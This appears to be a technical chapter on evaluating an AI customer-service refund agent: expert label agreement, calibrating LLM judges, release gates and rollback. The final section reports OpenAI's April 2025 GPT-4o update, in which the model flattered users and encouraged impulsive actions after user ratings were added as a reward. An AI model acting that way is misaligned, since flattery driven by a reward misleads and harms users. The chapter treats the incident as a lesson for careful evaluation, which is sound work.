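OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

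Two experts judging the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. These figures give full credit when both choose the same side, half when only one calls a tie, and none when they choose opposite sides. They are not corrected for chance. If experts preferred each side equally often and never declared a tie, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 70.8% would be about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. After accounting for chance, this is slightly better than the agreement among the refund experts, who agreed 80% of the time.

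Labels with this much disagreement limit what any score measured against them can show. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that experts make mistakes independently at the same rate, e. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.708, so e ≈ 0.18

A flawless grader would then match a single expert's verdict only about 82% of the time. If equally unreliable experts marked the agent's replies pass or fail, their mistakes in both directions would pull every pass rate towards 50%, so a true gain of 10 percentage points would appear as about 6.5.

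These figures depend on their assumptions, and the last assumption is the weakest. Experts trained in the same way often make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate. Some of GDPval's comparisons may have no right answer, since graders also weighed style and layout. Even so, a team whose agent scores 82% against one expert's labels can't assume that the other 18% are all the agent's errors.

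Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work they could easily tell from a professional's. The models were from 2025, so experts may well agree less about the work of today's stronger ones.

### One decision-maker, a vote or an adjudicator

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give the final say on quality to a single domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". This is quick and gives the team one standard. But if that expert misunderstands the policy, the mistake becomes ground truth, and there is no second reviewer who might disagree and catch it.

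A single expert can also be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A team with one decision-maker can easily test for this by mixing some already-reviewed traces into a later batch.

In a panel vote, several experts label each response and the majority decides. Under the simple error model above, a majority of three experts would be correct about 92% of the time, compared with 82% for one expert. A panel of three costs three times as much, and voting helps only with mistakes that experts make independently. If the shop's specialists all learned the returns policy from the same outdated training slides, the majority will choose the outdated rule.

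Adjudication takes less time than a panel of three. Two experts label separately, and a third, usually more senior, decides only the cases where they disagree, since a third vote could not change the others. For 200 refund traces at five minutes each, one expert needs about 17 hours and a panel of three needs 50. Two experts and an adjudicator need about 37 if the first two disagree on a fifth of the traces. The adjudicator can also consider both experts' written reasons, which are not used in a vote.

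All of this depends on experts labelling independently. In *ResearchRubrics*, one expert drafted each rubric, a second discussed it with the first until they were satisfied, and a third reviewed it last. That process can improve a rubric, but the reviewers' approval is weak evidence of what they would have written alone. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that people who check a rubric drafted by a language model may anchor on the draft, and a respected colleague's draft could well have the same effect.

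For a refund agent, a sensible compromise is to have one specialist label every trace and a second specialist label perhaps a fifth of them without seeing the first one's labels. The team can then measure how often the two disagree and send those cases to whoever is responsible for the refund policy.

### Unclear rules and legitimate differences

Husain and Shankar suggest that experts who have labelled responses separately meet to discuss their disagreements. They should ask which part of the rubric caused each disagreement and what rule would make similar cases clear. They then write the rule down and relabel the affected responses. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records why.

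Suppose a customer reports after seven months that the headphones now play for two hours on a charge instead of ten. One specialist passes a refusal because batteries wear out, and the other fails it because the item is faulty. Both have read the policy correctly, but it doesn't define "faulty". The company has to decide what the word means, and a vote between the two specialists would only hide the gap. *Autorubric* (2026) found a similar gap in a criterion called "factual accuracy", where agreement between two rounds of labelling had a kappa of 0.62. The disagreements were typically about whether leaving something out counted as a factual error.

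Missing information has a similar effect. Borgohain and Mariathas used tags that physicians had assigned separately to HealthBench's conversations. When the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, physicians split on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain but the conversation was clear, they split on 13.4%. Apparently physicians can agree on how to judge an answer to an open medical question, as long as they know the patient's situation. The refund team therefore has reason to check that both specialists saw the order and the full trace before concluding that they hold different views.

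But better information and clearer rules won't remove all disagreement. The tags explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the harshest graders would have achieved little. Most of the variation was specific to the combination of response, criterion and physician, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not say how much of it was chance.

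Experts can have legitimate differences. One specialist might offer a replacement first because customers usually want working headphones, while another offers the refund first because it is quicker. If both options comply with the policy and each specialist can see the other's point, forcing one answer would make the test worse, even though the labels would be more consistent. The team can write the expectation so that either option passes, or leave the criterion out. Where the difference matters, the team can store both verdicts so that later readers can distinguish a reply that every expert rejected from one that only half rejected.

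### When the reference set goes out of date

Suppose the shop cuts the period for returning faulty goods from twelve months to six, and 20 of the 200 entries in its reference set concern faults reported between six and twelve months after purchase. An agent that follows the new policy now fails all 20 and drops 10 percentage points, while one that still follows the old policy keeps its score, so the test favours the worse agent.

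Product changes have the same effect. If the company raises the agent's refund limit from $100 to $200, the correct result for a $150 refund changes from a handover to a payment.

When a policy changes, a specialist uses the policy version recorded in each entry to find and relabel the affected entries. The team saves the result as a new version of the set and keeps the old one to explain past decisions. Some errors show up only when a model is tested on the set. Anthropic notes that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

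A test set can also become uninformative while its labels remain correct, because once the agent passes every test, the results can't show further improvement. Husain and Shankar would run such tests less often or retire them, starting with the most expensive. Anthropic moves them into a separate suite that it runs continuously to catch old faults that return. A returning fault in refunds costs customers money, so it seems worth keeping at least the checks that code can run cheaply.

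Someone has to be responsible for this work. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing infrastructure, while domain experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks. In a small company, the specialist who has the final say on labels may have to do both. That specialist also needs to hear about policy changes before they take effect.

Scores from different versions of the ground-truth set can't be compared directly. If the agent scored 91% on version 14 and a new release scores 88% on version 15, the release may be worse or the questions may be harder. The team can find out which by running the old agent on version 15.

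## Checking automated judges against expert labels

Experts can read only a sample of the refund agent's conversations. An automated judge can label all of them, but it will get some wrong. To find out how many, experts label a few hundred responses that the judge has also labelled. This calibration set shows how often the judge passes a bad response and how often it fails a good one. The team can use those error rates to correct the judge's pass rate on thousands of responses that no expert has read. The correction applies only to the overall rate, so the team still won't know which individual verdicts are wrong.

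### From labels to a working judge

Husain and Shankar point out in *AI Evals* that a check needs no human labels if code can do it directly. For failures that take judgement to recognise, they recommend a separate judge for each type, because it is harder to make a judge agree with the experts when it looks for many kinds of error at once.

Husain and Shankar suggest 100 to 200 labelled responses for each judge, split into three sets. The training set, with 10% to 20% of the labels, supplies examples for the judge's instructions. The team tries out drafts of those instructions on the development set, which has 40% to 45%. The rest form the test set, which the team doesn't use until the judge is finished. Husain and Shankar would like the development and test sets to each have 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails. That takes at least 120 labels in addition to the training set, so 100 labels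 would be too few.

A judge for wrong refusals might have instructions like these: "Fail the reply if the customer describes a fault, the item arrived less than 12 months ago, and the agent refuses a refund because 30 days have passed. Otherwise, pass it." The instructions would be followed by a few training examples with the specialist's reasons. The judge also needs the customer's messages, the delivery date and the policy paragraph. Giving it the whole trace can make its judgments worse, so Husain and Shankar suggest removing one piece of context at a time and comparing the results with the expert labels.

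The team then runs the judge on the development set and reads the cases where it disagrees with the specialist. If the judge passed the headphones refusal because it didn't have the delivery date, the team adds the date. If it treated "the colour is all wrong" as a fault, the team defines a fault more clearly in the instructions. Sometimes the specialist misread the order, and the team has to correct the label. Software can rewrite a judge's instructions to raise agreement, but Husain and Shankar advise reading some disagreements first, since better wording won't supply a missing date or correct a bad label.

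Experts should label responses before they see the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a judge to check product recommendations, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. Seeing the verdict biases labellers towards agreeing with it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

Each round of changes also fits the judge's instructions more closely to the development set, so its results there become better than they would be on new cases. The team therefore measures the finished judge once on the test set. If the team changes the judge after seeing that result, it needs new test cases for the next measurement.

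### Why agreement is a poor measure

Suppose that experts and the finished judge both label 1,000 refund replies, of which 900 are correct. (A real team would have far fewer labels, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.)

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 810 | 30 | 840 |
| Judge fails | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judge's sensitivity is the share of correct replies that it passes, here 810 of 900, or 0.9. Its specificity is the share of incorrect replies that it fails, here 70 of 100, or 0.7. Some guides, including *AI Evals*, count a failure as the "positive" result, so their true positive rate is the specificity in this table.

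The judge agrees with the experts on 880 of 1,000 replies, or 88%. A judge that passed every reply would agree with them on 90%. When most replies are correct, a judge can get a high agreement score without finding any failures.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that several common measures have this weakness because they depend on how many passes and fails the sample contains. The paper recommends choosing between judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. This average is 0.8 for the judge in the table and 0.5 for the one that passes everything. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, ranks judges in the same order. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0.6 for the judge in the table, and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

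The way the team chose its labelled responses can distort these figures. In the earlier sampling example, the judge flagged 40 of the 43 failures that experts found, an apparent specificity of 93%. But experts read a much larger share of the flagged conversations than of the others. After weighting for that difference, the judge's specificity was about 60%.

A small test set gives only rough estimates, even if it is properly drawn. If it contains 45 failures and the judge catches 70% of them, the 95% margin of error on that rate (the judge's specificity) is about 13 percentage points either way. Experts also disagree with each other, so some of the judge's apparent errors will be mistakes in the expert labels.

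### The bias of the raw pass rate

In the table, the judge passes 84% of the replies although 90% are correct. It passes most of the correct replies and some of the incorrect ones:

judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this becomes:

judged rate = 0.3 + 0.6 × true rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error rates to show that the bias can go in either direction. If half the replies are correct, the judge passes 60%. If 75% are correct, its two kinds of error cancel out and its pass rate is accurate. Above 75%, it fails more correct replies than it passes incorrect ones, so its pass rate is too low. The errors also shrink differences, so a real gain of 10 percentage points appears as a gain of 6.

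Solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 78% of one version's replies and 84% of another's, the corrected rates are:

(0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.6 = 80%

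(0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.6 = 90%

The correction divides by Youden's J, so when J is close to zero, a small error in any of the inputs becomes a large error in the result.

### How expert labels limit precision

The corrected rate is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose experts have labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect replies, and the judge has scored so many others that chance variation in its pass rate is negligible. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then reduces to the following, where θ is the true rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect replies with expert labels:

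standard error = √( θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ ) / J

At a true rate of 90%:

standard error = √( 0.81 × 0.09 / 100 + 0.01 × 0.21 / 100 ) / 0.6 ≈ 0.046

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 81% to 99%, or 9 points either side of the estimate. Only more expert labels would narrow it, even if the judge scored another million replies.

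Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of sensitivity, because most of the replies are correct. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten replies of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In this example, their rule would give about 150 correct and 50 incorrect replies, which cuts the margin to about 7.5 points. That division suits a team that wants to know its pass rate, but one that mainly wants to know which failures its judge misses would still need more incorrect replies.

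The experts could get a more precise estimate without the judge by labelling 200 random replies and reporting the share that passed. At a pass rate of 90%, the margin of error would be about 4 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction is more precise than using the same number of labels directly. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85%, and at that level the correction helps only when the true pass rate is near 50%. At a true rate of 90%, both must be about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to help.

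With very few labels, the correction can give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity from only three labelled errors in its film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 calibration cases per condition. After correction, the interval for the difference between conditions included zero, so the result couldn't support a conclusion either way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate, which may help teams that can't collect many labels but have some idea of how bad their judge could be.

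### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judged rate by subtracting the judge's average error on the calibration set. The team doesn't have to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately:

corrected rate = judged rate on all replies − (judged rate on the calibration set − expert pass rate on the calibration set)

Suppose experts label 200 random refund replies and pass 178 (89%), while the judge passes 166 (83%) of the same replies. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too low on this sample. If the judge passes 84% of all refund replies, adding those 6 points gives a corrected rate of 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same idea in their method for choosing which responses experts should read.

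A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge receives:

corrected rate = expert pass rate on the calibration set + λ × (judged rate on all replies − judged rate on the calibration set)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 gives the experts' pass rate with no adjustment from the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. For the refund judge it is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 89 + 0.4 × (84 − 83) = 89.4%.

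Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. With the best λ, PPI++ has the lowest variance that any standard method can reach with pass/fail labels. Their formulas give the following 95% margins for a true rate of 90%, 200 random expert labels and a very large number of judged replies:

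| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.4 points | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.7 points | ±3.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.6 points | ±2.6 points |

With the weaker judge, only PPI++ improves on using the expert labels alone, and the gain is equivalent to adding about 60 labels, compared with about 300 with the better judge. A team with a mediocre judge may therefore benefit more from another two days of expert time than from a better formula.

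Chen and colleagues found larger differences on real data. They took human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same replies. They used a random tenth of the votes, roughly 40 to 50 for each pair of models, as the calibration set. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average, while the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly uninformative. The judges predicted these votes poorly, and in one comparison both had a J of only 0.14. Intervals around the raw judged rates were narrower, but in the worst cases none of them contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

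### When the pass rate changes

These comparisons favour prediction-powered inference, but they assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the replies the team wants to measure. Teams often want to label one set of replies and reuse it for months. Lee and colleagues show that, under one condition, the Rogan-Gladen correction is better suited to such reuse.

Suppose the team's judge passes 90% of the refund agent's correct replies and 30% of its incorrect ones. When the team calibrated the judge, the agent was right 80% of the time and the judge passed 78% of replies, so its average error was −2 points. The agent then improves to 90%, and the judge, with the same two pass rates, passes 84%. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses those rates and correctly estimates 90%. Prediction-powered inference with the old calibration set gives 84 + 2 = 86%, which is too low because the judge's average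 error depends on the mix of correct and incorrect replies, and that mix has changed.

The same problem could hide a sudden decline. If the agent's true pass rate fell from 80% to 50%, the judge would pass 60%. Prediction-powered inference would give an estimate of 62%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would give 50%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed accurate when the calibration and test data had different pass rates, but the other methods they compared did not. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of change to future work.

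The correction works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of replies could change them, and suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long replies. In practice, teams often assume stable error rates without checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, measured a judge on 164 labelled pairs and used the results to correct its verdicts on 65,704. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, so the paper calls the assumption that the error rates apply to such pairs "plausible but untested".

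### When the judge's error rates differ between versions

Suppose a new version of the refund agent is no better than the old one, with 80% of its replies still correct. But its wrong replies are more convincing, so the judge catches only 50% of them instead of 70%. The judge passes 0.9 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 82% of the new version's replies, compared with 78% of the old version's. Correcting both scores with the old error rates gives 86.7% and 80%, which increases the false gain from 4 points to 6.7.

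*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens whenever compared models share one calibration set, because the correction divides any mismatch in the judge's errors by J. The result also looks more certain than it is, because both versions use the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and much of the uncertainty cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. With 100 labels of each kind and a very large number of judged replies, the false gain of 6.7 points would have a margin of error of only about 1.2 points.

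In one of Fiedler's tests, two judges assessed the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the comparison came out as follows:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judged rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
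| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same calibration for both models made the already wrong estimate much worse. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimate was three times too large and its interval still missed the true value.

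Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between the two values, and a confidence interval for that difference. An interval that clearly excludes zero is a good reason not to share calibration between the models, but one that includes zero is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the confidence interval for that gap excluded zero.

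Fiedler studied small models answering exam questions. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, looked for the same problem in agents, using 35 public versions of a coding agent and 250 software issues. Automated tests had already established whether each fix worked. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged the fixes by reading the issue and the code, without running anything.

The judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents. On the same issues, false acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the more successful half of the agents than for the other half. In Li's analysis of expert-labelled web agents, all 15 evaluators also accepted failures by the strongest of four agents more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. These results suggest that a team's judge may become less reliable as its agent gets better, but they are associations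 among existing agents and don't establish that improving an agent makes a judge more lenient.

Li also compared each version with its predecessor, using the predecessor's error rates to correct the new version's score. This raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Part of the increase is probably ordinary sampling error that the correction amplified, since the judges' typical error rates imply a J of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Even so, a team in this position would have made already bad scores worse by correcting them with old labels.

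On *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, one judge ranked two agents in the opposite order from the benchmark's own scoring, which put them nine points apart. The judge penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignores. If only one version of the refund agent had such a habit, labels on the other version's responses would not reveal the problem.

For the refund agent, the safest design is to label a random sample of replies from each version and use PPI++ on each. If the new version has no labels yet, the team can use the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates, since it is the only one of these methods that allows for a changed pass rate, but they should treat the result as provisional.

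### When to check a judge again

A new version of the agent requires new expert labels. Some teams monitor a judge by having it rescore a fixed set of labelled replies, which shows whether the judge itself has changed. Li points out that this cannot detect the judge's errors on the new version's replies, which are not in the set, and recommends that experts label both versions' replies to the same requests. The judge adds little to this comparison. With 80 labelled coding tasks, it narrowed the interval by only 5%. The decision to release a version that is only slightly better will therefore depend mostly on the expert labels.

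A new policy can make both the judge's instructions and the expert labels outdated. If the shop shortens the period for returning faulty goods, a judge with the old rule will still agree with the old expert labels, so testing it on those labels won't reveal the problem. Once the specialist has relabelled the affected replies, the team can rewrite the judge's instructions and test the judge again.

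Checking a new judge model takes less expert work. Fiedler notes that the team can run it on replies that experts have already labelled and calculate its error rates, provided those replies still represent the agent's current work.

Changing the judge can affect scores in ways that are hard to predict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one, although people often expect newer judges to be stricter. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Reading its explanations would not have exposed the fault, because it still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same model did not have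 this problem when it scored code reviews. Good results on another task or with another prompt are therefore weak evidence that a judge will work on, for example, responses about refunds.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on examples of known quality before a team starts using a new judge. The team first checks whether the scores have bunched together, and rejects the judge if they have. It then checks whether the order of the examples has changed by more than the judge's normal variation between runs. If so, the team has to rescore old work with the new judge, because no formula can convert the old scores. If only the general level of the scores has moved, recalibration is enough. For a pass/fail judge, the team instead measures sensitivity and specificity again.

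The model behind a judge can also change without the team's knowledge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that providers update the models they host, sometimes silently. Rerunning the judge on the labelled replies every few weeks takes little effort and would catch such a change.

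## Deciding whether a new version can be released

Suppose the refund team rewrites its agent's instructions so that the agent checks for a reported fault before it applies the 30-day rule. The new version refunds the owner of the headphones. The team still must check whether the new version also refunds customers who simply dislike the colour, and whether it has become worse at anything else.

Teams usually test this in stages, with stored requests first and real customers last. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends starting with known failures and moving through simulation and restricted tool use to a trial without side effects, a small live rollout and continuous monitoring. For the refund agent, the stages might be:

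| Stage | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression cases | Old faults that have come back | Faults nobody has recorded |
| Harder cases | Improvement on requests the agent often gets wrong | Side effects on ordinary requests |
| Expert reading of changed replies | Bad replies that the automated judge passed | Rare faults |
| Copied traffic, replies hidden | Kinds of request missing from the reference set | Customers' reactions |
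| Small live trial | Customers' reactions, trouble with real payments | Rare or delayed harm |
| Full release | Rare faults | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

The order of independent review and the small live trial varies. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Ponduru that puts the trial first. For refunds, it seems better to have the specialist review first, because the shop can't easily take back money it has paid by mistake.

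Each stage has to test the whole agent, including its tools and permissions. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the software company Box tests each model together with the code around it, because that code can affect the results more than the choice among leading models does.

### Requests the agent must still get right

Regression cases are stored requests that earlier versions handled correctly. Anthropic expects an agent to pass nearly 100% of them, because a lower score suggests a change has broken something. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* is stricter and allows no regressions on top-priority scenarios.

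An agent can reply differently each time it gets the same request, so requiring it to pass every regression case can block a good version by chance. If the agent gets each of 100 cases right 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of passing them all in one run. At 95%, the chance is 0.6%. Rerunning the suite until every case passes would let real faults through. The team could instead rerun each failed request 20 times on both versions. If the old version passes all 20 runs and the new one passes 14, the change has probably made the agent less reliable on that request.

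A pass rate from single runs can also make an agent look more dependable than it is. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42, or 42%

This assumes that every request has the same 75% chance of success. An agent that always succeeds on three-quarters of the requests and always fails the rest would also score 75%, but it would get those same requests right three times in a row. The team has to run each request several times to tell these two agents apart.

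*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a release gate with three possible outcomes. The team first chooses the smallest decline it wants to detect and the minimum coverage its tests must reach. It then releases a version that passes with enough coverage and blocks one that fails. If the results are inconclusive or the coverage is too low, a person reviews the version and decides whether to release it.

Some checks should cover what the agent did as well as what it wrote. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a case study of an automated gate, evidence coverage was the measure that best identified severe regressions. The paper recommends combining checks on content with checks on speed, routing and the use of evidence. For refunds, code can confirm that the agent opened the order and the policy before it replied, and that it issued the payment only once. Microsoft's November 2026 guide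 to releasing agents on its Foundry platform lists unsafe retries among the common failures of an order-refund agent. An agent that retries a slow payment could pay the customer twice and still send a good reply.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the new version handles 100 randomly chosen refund requests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

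(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After a hundred clean cases, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3%, which would mean 30 wrong replies a day at 1,000 conversations a day. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or one wrong reply a day, the team needs about 3,000 clean cases. At five minutes each, a specialist would need 250 hours to read them.

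A single failure in 100 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7%. Errors in checking raise it too. If the team relies on a judge that catches only 70% of failures, and experts find no failures among the replies it flags, the bound for 100 cases is 4.3%.

The bound applies only to the kind of requests the team sampled. Regression cases are mostly old failures, so passing all of them doesn't put a limit on the failure rate in ordinary traffic. The team also learns much less from twenty rewordings of the headphones request than from requests by twenty separate customers. As with a judge's test set, the team needs new cases after it changes the agent in response to a failure.

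Testing is a weak protection against rare failures that would do serious damage. The team would do better to put a limit in the payment system so that the agent cannot pay more than $100. A few tests can then check that the limit works.

### Comparing two versions on the same requests

To measure improvement, the team also needs harder requests that the old version often gets wrong. Suppose it has 200 of these and runs both versions on each:

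| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 152 | 8 |
| Old version fails | 18 | 22 |

The new version raises the pass rate on 200 requests from 80% to 85%. It fixes 18 failures but breaks 8 requests that used to pass, for a net gain of 10.

Only the 26 requests with changed verdicts help show which version is better. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, would be about 0.08. This exact two-sided p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A split of 19 to 7 would have given 0.03, so a team that applied the threshold mechanically could reverse its decision over one verdict.

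Pairing the results still helps. If the team had tested each version on a different set of 200 requests and got the same pass rates, the p-value would have been about 0.19.

Some of the 26 changes may not be caused by the new instructions, since the agent's replies vary from run to run. The team can check by running the old version twice on the same 200 requests. If 20 verdicts change between those two runs, most of the 26 could be ordinary variation.

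Trying many candidates also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. Microsoft's optimiser searches over instructions, tool descriptions and models for a better agent. If it tried ten candidates that were no better than the old version, and the tests were independent, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one looked significantly better. An engineer therefore reviews the chosen candidate, and Microsoft tests it on a regression suite held back from the search. *AgentDevel* (2026), which manages an agent's changes much as engineers manage software releases, produces only one candidate per round and discards it if it fails the gate. However, it counts fixes and breaks on its training examples, so a team copying it would also need a separate test set.

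A team that switches to a cheaper model wants instead to know that the agent hasn't become much worse, and a p-value above 0.05 doesn't establish that. Microsoft recommends setting a quality floor and an allowed margin beforehand. If verdicts changed on 13% of requests, as in the table, the team would need nearly 900 requests to show with 95% confidence that the cheaper model was no more than 2 percentage points worse, even if both versions had the same pass rate.

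### Reading what changed

The specialist can read all 26 changed verdicts in a little over two hours. The 8 breaks need the most attention, whatever the p-value. They count equally toward it, but one might be a correct decision that the judge misread, and another might be an $80 refund for an unwanted coat returned on day 45.

A pattern among the breaks matters more than their number. If most of them are refunds for unwanted goods, the new instructions probably define a fault too loosely. The team can correct the definition and test again, which is better than releasing a version with a known problem because it fixed 18 other requests. If the 8 breaks have nothing in common and don't recur when the team reruns the requests, the team has less reason to hold the version back.

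The specialist should also read some replies that changed while the verdict stayed the same. A judge may pass both an old refusal and a more persuasive new one. Hiding which version produced each reply makes it harder for the specialist to favour the version the team hopes to release.

### Copied traffic and a small live trial

In a shadow trial, the new version receives copies of real requests while the old version still serves customers. The team records the new version's replies, but nobody acts on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow trials for high-risk uses such as clinical software, because a team can assess accuracy and safety without risk to patients. A shadow trial can also reveal kinds of requests that the test set left out.

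A shadow trial is harder to run for an agent than for a system that only answers questions. The new version must not pay real refunds, so it needs an imitation payment tool. The customer also sees only the live agent's replies. If the live agent refuses a refund for headphones and the new version asks what is wrong with them, the customer's next message will be a response to the refusal. The trial is therefore most informative about the agent's first replies. Testing later turns requires a simulated customer or a live trial.

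In a small live trial, often called a canary release, the new version serves a few real customers. At 5% of the refund traffic, it would handle 50 conversations a day. If it had a fault that affected one conversation in 200, the fault would have an 83% chance of appearing at least once in a week, though somebody would still have to notice it. It would affect about two customers in that week, compared with 35 in a full release.

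A trial of this size takes a long time to show an improvement. Suppose 80% of customers currently get their problem solved without contacting the shop again, and the new version would raise this to 85%. The team would need about 430 conversations on the new version, which would take more than eight days, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Before full release, a trial this small is mainly useful for finding serious faults while they affect few customers.

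### A way back

A team may want the old version back even after the new one has gone through every stage. In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of companies with at least 100 employees, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. Marshall reports that 45% of this group either saw performance fall and had to rework the application, or went back to the original model. The survey combined these two outcomes, so it doesn't show how many companies went back.

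To restore an old version, the team needs its complete configuration, including the instructions, model, tools, permissions and approval rules. It also helps to agree beforehand on what will trigger a rollback, such as any duplicate payment, because people may be reluctant to withdraw a version they have just approved. Restoring the old version doesn't recover refunds the new one has already paid, so the team also needs a list of the conversations the new version handled so that somebody can correct the mistakes.

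### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release mistake involving GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update made the model try too hard to please people. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score highly. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer an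 agreeable answer.

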